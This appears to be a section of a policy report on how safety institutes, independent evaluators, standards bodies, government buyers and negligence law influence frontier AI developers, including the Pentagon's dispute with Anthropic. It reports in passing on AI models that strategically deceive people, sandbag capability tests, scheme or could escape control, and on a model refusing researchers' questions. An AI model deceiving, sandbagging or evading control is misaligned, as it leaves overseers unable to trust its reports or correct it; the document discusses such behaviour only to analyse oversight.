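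The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do classified work. Their staff could check the benchmark without publishing it. This would take some extra time and money but would involve at least part of the research community.

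### Institutes as funders of research

Institutes can also influence what gets researched by funding it. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund with more than £15 million initially available for alignment research. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Such a fund lets a public body support research on questions that no laboratory has made a top priority, such as how to tell whether a model is sandbagging. However, a fund that takes developers' money has to be careful about who chooses the questions.

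Funding produces findings and people who understand them, but it doesn't require anyone to act on those findings. It matters most when the funder also tests models. If AISI pays for a new sandbagging test, its staff can try the test on the next unreleased model they receive, which an academic group could not do. The developer then gets a result about its own model, rather than a paper its engineers might not read.

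Cavanaugh and Camilleri would still prefer AISI not to become a research funder, because they think it should concentrate on what nobody else can do and avoid overstretching its technical staff. They suggest that it work with ARIA, the UK's agency for ambitious research, on neglected problems such as tracing which AI agent did what. They also want AISI to build on Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. Shared software may spread research more effectively than grants, because a tester in another country can run an existing Inspect test on a different model without starting again.

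Separately from AISI, the British government has an £11 million fund for new technology to check AI systems. By contrast, the American order directed the Office of Management and Budget to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds for AI that detects software vulnerabilities. This is security research and would help alignment only indirectly.

### Evaluators outside government

METR and Apollo Research do similar work independently of government. METR measures how capable AI agents are and whether they could escape control. Apollo specialises in testing for scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

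Apollo gave Anthropic one of the clearest alignment findings to reach a developer before a launch. Anthropic disclosed in the Claude Opus 4 system card, published in May 2025, that Apollo had tested an early version of the model, found that it strategically deceived people at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version and said that it had addressed the underlying problem. Apollo's advice was not binding, and Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so Apollo may have confirmed a decision more than caused one, although the system card did make its warning public.

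Who funds an evaluator affects how far its verdict can be trusted. METR relies on donations and says it has not accepted payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. A firm whose income comes from developers has more to lose by displeasing one. The Federation of American Scientists raises the same concern, and prefers the federal centres partly because their contracts restrict outside work, which keeps developers' money out. Those centres depend on defence agencies instead, so they would have a conflict of interest when judging a model that the military wanted to use.

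Besides any constraints from funding, an evaluator that sees confidential material usually has to sign an agreement about what it may reveal. When METR published its assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required review and approval of the text, but readers still can't tell what the report would have contained without that condition.

The developer can also decline to renew an agreement, or offer a week of access when the evaluator wanted a month. British MPs heard in 2026 that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The rules on outside testing in the EU's Code partly fix this for companies that have signed it.

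According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private evaluators can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This argument applies to cyber and weapons tests that depend on classified knowledge, but much less to tests for deception, where the relevant expertise is mostly in universities, non-profits and the companies themselves.

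### Is access by consent just voluntary adoption?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that none of it is an outside channel, because the developer chooses whether to sign an agreement, which model to share, how long the testers get, and what to do with their report. On this view, a developer that fixes the flaw does so because it finds the report useful, just as it might act on a report from a paid consultant.

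A developer can refuse to be tested or to act on the findings, but these are separate decisions. It agrees to a test before it knows the result. Afterwards, government officials also know what the test found, and the developer may have to deal with them again over its next model, a government contract or a bill. This makes a known flaw harder to ignore than one the developer never looked for. By contrast, a company that chooses techniques from journals can leave a paper unread without anyone else knowing.

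Developers may not be entirely free in choosing to sign either. The American agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory reviews. Negotiations take longer than a day, so the agreements can't have been a response to those reports, but a developer that expects regulation has a reason to show that voluntary testing works. September's events also suggest that a request from a powerful government influences developers even without a statute, though that request was for less testing, which worked against AISI.

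This answers only part of the objection. The 2025 tests show that an institute can change what a willing developer does by finding problems the developer had missed, but not that it could influence an unwilling one. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached the same view of AISI, concluding that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public body disagree about a model's safety. Such disagreement is the hardest case, and at present the company's decision stands by default.

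The committee wants a law to change this, with a new regulator that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block a release. Narayan set out the government's more limited plans in October. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

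Under the committee's plan, the regulator would be separate from AISI, which would keep supplying the technical evidence. This separation is practical because a company would be tempted to give a regulator that could stop its launch only what the law required, whereas OpenAI let AISI read its monitors' reasoning and built special configurations for AISI's testers. A legal right of access would protect AISI against a repeat of what happened in September, but it would not by itself produce the weekly meetings in which most of the 2025 repairs began.

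## Standards bodies

A technical standard is a published document that explains how to make, test or manage something, in enough detail for different companies to do it the same way. A food standard, for instance, might set a maximum level of lead and name the laboratory test for it. If a committee wrote a good test for deception into an AI standard, developers in many countries could face a demand to run it. Existing AI standards mostly cover how a company organises its work, and the EU has held back from requesting any for frontier models.

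### From request to published text

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001. In June 2021, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards, including those that support the AI Act. European committees usually try to build on ISO/IEC texts, partly because world trade rules prevent countries from using standards to block imports.

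The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies. Each one brings together companies, officials and civil society groups from its country, casts the country's vote and appoints experts to do the drafting. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, divide the process for a standard that supports EU law into six steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request, with a deadline, listing the parts of the law to cover.
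2. Experts write a draft and have to reach consensus on it.
3. National bodies comment and vote on the complete draft, a stage called the enquiry.
4. National bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

During the enquiry, countries sometimes ask for opposite changes. The experts can look for a compromise, reject a country's comment and risk its "no" in the formal vote, or leave out the disputed material. A new test for deception would be an obvious thing to leave out if specialists still disagreed about how well it worked.

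EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023 with a deadline of 30 April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. The enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, an entry in an online shop for standards. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

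The process took almost three years and five months from the Commission's request. It began two months after OpenAI launched GPT-4, and by the time it ended OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Other standards are further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* forecasts that a standard on logging (keeping records of what a system does) will be published in May 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to December 2027 and August 2028 so that the standards could be ready.

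### How a voluntary standard gains force

Once the Commission has cited a standard, regulators and courts presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. For example, if a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, an inspector who doubts its quality management has to overcome that presumption. A competitor can ignore the standard and interpret the law itself, but then it has to persuade the inspector that its approach is good enough.

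The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* offers the same presumption to general-purpose models, so a standard for them could give frontier developers more legal protection than the Code does. But the Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems, and MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards for general-purpose models while it tests the Code. For now, a frontier developer will encounter the European standards mainly if it sells a high-risk system, or if a customer that sells one asks it for documents.

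Standards can also matter without any presumption. If a hospital wrote ISO/IEC 42001 into a contract, a supplier that departed from it would be in breach. If a developer promised in its safety framework to follow a standard, an Illinois auditor could check whether it had. An injured person might cite a standard in a negligence case as evidence of what a reasonable company does. An insurer might ask about a standard before selling a policy.

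### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews that govern how it develops or uses AI. A developer could meet such requirements by putting someone in charge of each risk, keeping records and holding regular reviews. An auditor could confirm this without running a model, so a certificate is weak evidence about whether the developer's model deceives people.

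In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management rules and found it unsuitable. It saw "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in how they understand risk and in the purpose of their management systems. The difference over risk is probably close to one that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes. ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so risk can include opportunities, while safety standards define it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Under ISO 31000's definition, a developer could list a delayed launch as a risk alongside an injury to a user.

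| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | An organisation's AI management system |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published in 2023 | General guidance on managing AI risks |
| EN 18286 | In legal effect since October 2026 | Quality management for providers of high-risk systems |
| prEN 18228 | Draft | A process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
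| prEN 18229-1 | Draft | Logging |

None of these documents is about misaligned behaviour. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, comes closest, because it requires a provider to identify hazards, control them and monitor whether the controls work. A tendency to deceive users could count as a hazard. But StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* shows that the provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as a signatory of the Code sets its own risk tiers. The Ada Lovelace Institute says JTC 21's standards focus on procedure and documentation, and has proposed a benchmarking institute to write more substantive ones.

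The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence or resources. A reliable test for sandbagging would fit these criteria better than a rule about who signs off a risk register.

### Two attempts to bring research into standards

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to adapt ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to frontier models. The NIST framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* adds advice for developers of large models under each function.

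For example, NIST advises organisations to identify how likely and how large each of a system's impacts would be. Under that heading, the profile covers models that manipulate or deceive people, deliberately underperform in tests for dangerous capabilities, or have situational awareness, which means knowing facts about their own circumstances, such as that they are being tested. The profile also recommends that developers set limits on acceptable risk, check them before each major stage of development, and track important risks that nobody can yet measure.

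The clearest case of borrowing is version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile, from January 2025, which took in actions from the generative AI profile NIST had published the previous July. There is weaker evidence that the Berkeley profile influenced official bodies. Like the profile, the EU's Code, which came out six months after version 1.1, tells testers to guard against sandbagging, but its drafters could have got that from many other papers. In February 2026 Ziosi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Berkeley profile, still classed it as a proposal independent of the official work of NIST and the EU. Developers can follow it voluntarily, but doing so gives them no presumption of conformity.

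The AI Standards Lab, a research group, went further and wrote text for committees to copy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) catalogues ways general-purpose AI can go wrong and what developers can do about each. The catalogue is in the public domain, so drafters can paste entries into a standard and edit them without asking permission or giving credit. Each entry describes a risk or a measure and leaves the committee to decide when to use it.

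This licence makes the catalogue easy to use but its influence hard to trace, because a committee could copy a page without naming the source. JTC 21 is preparing a checklist for managing AI risks, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The catalogue is also meant to be used as a checklist, but that similarity doesn't show that JTC 21 used it, and the committee's experts can't discuss unfinished drafts in public. The catalogue is mainly about general-purpose models, whereas the Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems.

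Gipiškis and colleagues label some of the catalogue's measures experimental, such as training a model so that modifying it for malicious purposes becomes too expensive. These measures would face another obstacle. The Commission's definition of "state of the art" for standards, which the paper quotes, covers methods "accepted as good practice" and does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage. The Code uses "state of the art" for methods that go beyond what providers already accept. A promising new alignment method could therefore create a duty under the Code years before a standards committee considered it ready.

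### Where there is no agreed method

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management for frontier AI, from planning to mitigation, and found three kinds of unsolved problem: experts have not agreed on a method, developers' practices conflict with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but companies do it badly.

When companies neglect a sound method, a standards committee can help by writing it down so that auditors can check for it. A committee can also adapt older rules that don't suit frontier AI. For example, safety standards require a manufacturer to define a product's intended use, which is simple for a pacemaker but hard for a general-purpose model that people use for tasks as different as writing poetry and getting medical advice. But when experts haven't agreed on a method, a committee has nothing sound to standardise, and the paper assigns such problems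 to the researchers, developers or evaluators best placed to work on them.

The paper lists problems but doesn't propose solutions. The list doesn't rank topics by how well the field understands them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a topic may have few listed problems because researchers have barely explored it.

Thresholds are particularly hard to set. Pouget and colleagues point out that food scientists can set a safe level of lead because they have long experience and laboratory tests, whereas the experts writing the AI Act's standards are unlikely to find similar numbers. The Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable". A standard could explain who should judge this and what evidence they need, but two competent teams might still judge the same system differently.

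### Whether to standardise early

Early standards can lock in weak methods. The presumption of conformity makes this worse, because a company that follows an outdated standard keeps its legal protection until the Commission withdraws or restricts the citation. EU member states and the European Parliament can ask the Commission to do this, but a researcher who finds a flaw in a test has to persuade one of them to ask. Companies that have paid to comply will have a reason to defend the old version.

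Waiting also causes problems, since without a standard each company can choose its own method and inspectors have no common one to compare it with. CEN and CENELEC have leaned towards publishing sooner. In October 2025 they decided that a draft could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. If a draft skips the vote, JTC 21 leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it starts preparing as soon as it publishes the first. This speeds up publication, but the committee may knowingly publish a text with faults.

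A plan to revise the standard later works only if revision is fast. EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the start of its enquiry to legal effect. At that speed, a revision would take about a year to have legal effect even if the experts had agreed on every word in advance.

Putting only the stable parts in the standard would make more sense. A committee could require developers to test for sandbagging, document their methods and let an outsider repeat the test. The best current tests could go in a separate list. Ziosi and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already publish technical guidance that is easy to update. But the list would need an independent owner, because developers could leave inconvenient tests off one they controlled.

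### Who can afford to take part

CEN and CENELEC provide neither pay nor travel expenses to the experts who write their standards, and national bodies typically charge a fee to join their committees. A large company can treat an employee's time on a committee as a business expense, but a university researcher would have to find the money and spend time on drafts that can't appear in academic papers because of confidentiality rules.

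Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The Commission replied that, in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also argued that standards need industry's technical knowledge and companies are their main users. Someone who can work on a draft every week has more influence than someone who attends twice a year, so a head count doesn't settle the complaint. Outsiders also can't check the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The complainants also want consultants to disclose their clients.

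The EU funds some of the non-industry groups that take part in standards work. The Commission gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but these grants cover all standards, not just those for AI. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A consumer organisation has good reason to care about misleading chatbots, but it may not have anyone who can judge a test for sandbagging.

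An alignment researcher without a committee seat can comment during the public enquiry, which is open to any stakeholder, but by then the experts have agreed on a complete draft. If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, even a serious flaw that a comment exposes in a test can't be fixed until the next version.

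## What governments and companies require when they buy AI

A large customer can demand things of a developer that no law requires. The customer states a requirement in a tender (an invitation to compete for a contract) or in the contract itself, then accepts or excludes the product based on the evidence the supplier sends. For example, a tax authority buying a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions might ask for test results showing how often the model invents tax rules. A developer that refuses loses that sale but can still sell to other customers.

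Regulation leaves developers less choice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, the company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, and redeployed them after the department lifted the restrictions.

In the deterrence formula, a purchase condition leaves the fine at zero and raises *b*, the developer's private benefit, by the profit on the sale. A small contract can therefore cover the cost of only a cheap measure.

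### What the official rules ask for

US civilian agencies buy AI under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. In its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep monitoring a system's performance and risks. Suppliers can't train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely impact and keep people in charge of them.

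Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an executive order against what the Trump administration calls "woke AI". It requires large language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers have to provide an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar technical summary, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. This memorandum comes closest to alignment research because it says models should acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, and researchers can measure how well they do this. But it doesn't require any particular test, and a developer can meet most of the demands with documents it already publishes.

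Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, gives researchers a more direct role. It applies to systems that help officials make administrative decisions, such as who qualifies for a benefit, so it would not affect a developer whose models officials use only to draft emails. The department has to score the system's potential impact and test it for bias. When the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it. If the impact is high enough, qualified experts must also review the system, and they can come from a university or a non-profit. A reviewer who knew the research on deceptive models could raise it before the system went into use.

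The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what Anthropic had to do to supply the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company spent 18 months getting a security clearance for classified work. The department and outside cloud providers also test every new Claude model before they approve it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, so an official who had read a paper on sandbagging could add a test for it without the company's agreement. Some bills before Congress would make government testing compulsory, but a buyer can test models without a new law.

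In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added a different kind of condition when he instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause restricts how far a supplier can limit the military's use of its model, and does not require the supplier to provide any evidence about the model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a particular use.

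In the autumn of 2025, while discussing a new platform called GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also thought that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

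Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

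Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
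| Why Hegseth acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that the government's whole rationale was in one four-page memo. The government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say "we are very close here".

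The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin's order gives much less weight to what appears to be the same episode. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

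The appeals court also accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself limit military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Under this reading, a government buyer can treat a model's trained refusals as a security risk, which could matter to every developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

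Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority worried that Claude was "still unpredictable". Alignment researchers would agree with him, but other frontier models are unpredictable too, so unpredictability is a better reason to test all of them than to exclude one supplier.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government only had to win once. The FASCSA designation remains in force, though contractors don't have to remove Claude from their defence work until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the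 request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch.

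On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that the company prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of prohibitions than the two restrictions the California court described. The Pentagon has also had difficulty ending its use of Claude. Freedom Bunker cites CNBC reporting that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

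### When a buyer wants fewer limits

In this dispute the developer set the safety limits, and the customer used its buying power to remove them. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Elected governments do decide how to fight wars, and an officer who relies on a model during an operation needs to know it won't refuse an order halfway through.

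That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic. It also doesn't address Amodei's claim that Claude made too many mistakes to choose targets without supervision. If he was right, removing a sentence from the contract would not make Claude more accurate. The Pentagon could have investigated this, since it already tests each new Claude model.

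Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Such a buyer can choose whichever developer imposes the fewest limits, and the cautious company then loses the sale, much as in the uneven-adoption argument.

Even before the dispute, government customers had obtained changes to the product as well as the paperwork. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Loosening safeguards can be sensible, since disease researchers, for example, may need answers about dangerous viruses that Claude should not give to everyone. An important customer can therefore get a developer to build a different product, and a customer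 that wanted stricter safeguards could try the same thing.

### What corporate customers ask for

Before a bank buys an AI service, its security staff usually send the supplier a questionnaire. They might ask where the supplier stores data, which employees can read it, and whether an outside auditor has checked the security controls. The bank may also require a certificate for a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. If the product is an agent, the contract might specify which systems it can open, which actions need a person's approval, how long the supplier keeps logs, and who pays for the agent's mistakes.

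The terms that governments and companies set when they buy AI mostly concern the supplier's organisation or the software around the model. For example, a bank might insist that no agent can transfer more than €10,000 without approval. An engineer can add that limit to the payment system in an afternoon without changing how likely the model is to attempt a bad transfer. The limit is still worth having because it prevents the loss. To influence how the model is trained, the bank would have to ask about the model's behaviour, for instance how often the agent exceeds its instructions in a specified test, and reject suppliers that score badly.

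Contracts between companies are usually confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a clause like that changed a model. Even if the model visibly improved, the clause may not be the cause, because a developer has reason to make its agents more obedient without any customer asking.

The California case contains unusually good evidence of how corporate customers react to pressure. After the government acted against Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. The customers' response to the government's hostility added to the harm Anthropic suffered for refusing to drop its two limits.

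### How large the contracts are

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg figures that Mowshowitz cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The share is easy to calculate:

- Annualised revenue: $16.8 billion × 4 = $67.2 billion
- Pentagon agreement as a share of revenue: $0.1 billion ÷ $67.2 billion = about 0.15%

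At that rate, Anthropic takes in the agreement's maximum total value of $200 million in about 26 hours. The agreement was a larger share of revenue when Anthropic signed it, because the company was much smaller. But all its contracts with government agencies together account for less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's report on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

A company could lose more when a government also controls what its contractors buy. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion would be about 3% of the annualised figure, or 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the damage, since it was asking the court to stop the measures. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all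 business with Anthropic, so a government can't count on having that much leverage.

The profit on a contract further limits what a buyer can get a developer to do. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, so the Pentagon agreement would bring in about $11 million a year in profit. The figure may be higher, because one more customer adds little to the company's research costs. A developer would still run a $1 million sandbagging test to win a contract of that size, but it would be unlikely to spend $500 million retraining its main model unless many other customers asked for the same thing.

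## Courts and insurers

Someone injured by a developer's product can sue for the full cost of the injury. The developer can't avoid that claim by selling to somebody else, as it might when a customer withholds its business. Most suits come after the harm, so they improve safety mainly by giving developers and their insurers a reason to prevent future injuries.

### Negligence and product liability

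In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused their injury by doing so. For example, a pedestrian might sue a delivery firm that never checked its vans' brakes. Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable when a defect in its product injures someone. The defect can be in the design, as with a heater that tips over easily, or in the warnings. In many American states, a plaintiff who challenges a design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger.

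Research can help a plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable. If researchers had published evidence that chatbots tend to agree with deluded users, a developer would struggle to claim that nobody could have expected its own chatbot to do so. Research can also show that a safer method was available, such as a filter that catches those conversations with few false alarms. An expert witness normally presents the findings. An American judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable, so a result that other groups have reproduced is more useful in court.

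Published research can count against a company in court even if the company never wanted it or read it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which meant testing their products and keeping up with published science. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. When the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the previous directive, it looked to the most advanced accessible knowledge rather than the industry's usual practice.

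### The negligence formula

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeal about a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. The barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended and so would bear part of the loss.

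Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when:

B < PL

Crews were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour, so an accident was quite likely. Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours, and he reduced the owner's compensation. (His P is the probability of harm, whereas *p* in the deterrence formula is the chance of a fine.)

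Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million and prevent a cyberattack that would cost the public $50 billion. If the best estimate of the attack's probability is 0.01%, PL is $5 million and the developer can reasonably skip the safeguard. Researchers then show that the model needs much less human help with such an attack than expected, which raises the estimate to 0.1%. PL is now $50 million, so skipping the safeguard is negligent, even though the safeguard costs the same and no lawmaker has acted.

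The result changes at a probability of 0.04%, because 0.04% of $50 billion is $20 million. At a trial, the developer's expert might estimate 0.01% and the plaintiff's expert 0.1%. Jurors rarely do such calculations, and even if they did, they would have to decide which expert to believe. Evidence about P could therefore decide the case if it were strong enough to show whether P is above or below 0.04%.

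Few safeguards remove a risk completely, so their effectiveness also matters. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one modern economists use, which usually compares the cost of additional care with the harm that care would prevent. In the example, a safeguard that stops half the attacks still justifies its cost because it prevents $25 million of expected harm, but one that stops a third prevents less than $17 million and does not.

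A developer that can't pay for the harm has less reason to prevent it. If the developer in the example could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability would be 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million. The safeguard costs twice that, so the developer may still decline it even though a court would call the decision negligent. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

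### When no laboratory uses the safer method

Fifteen years before the barge case, Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, considered whether a company can defend itself by pointing out that its competitors are no more careful. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Captains of other tows had heard that morning's weather forecast, or something like it, and taken shelter. The evening forecast was worse, but the captains of the *Hooper* and *Montrose* heard neither forecast because the only radios aboard were their own and didn't work.

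Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed normal practice. Hand rejected that defence. He wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

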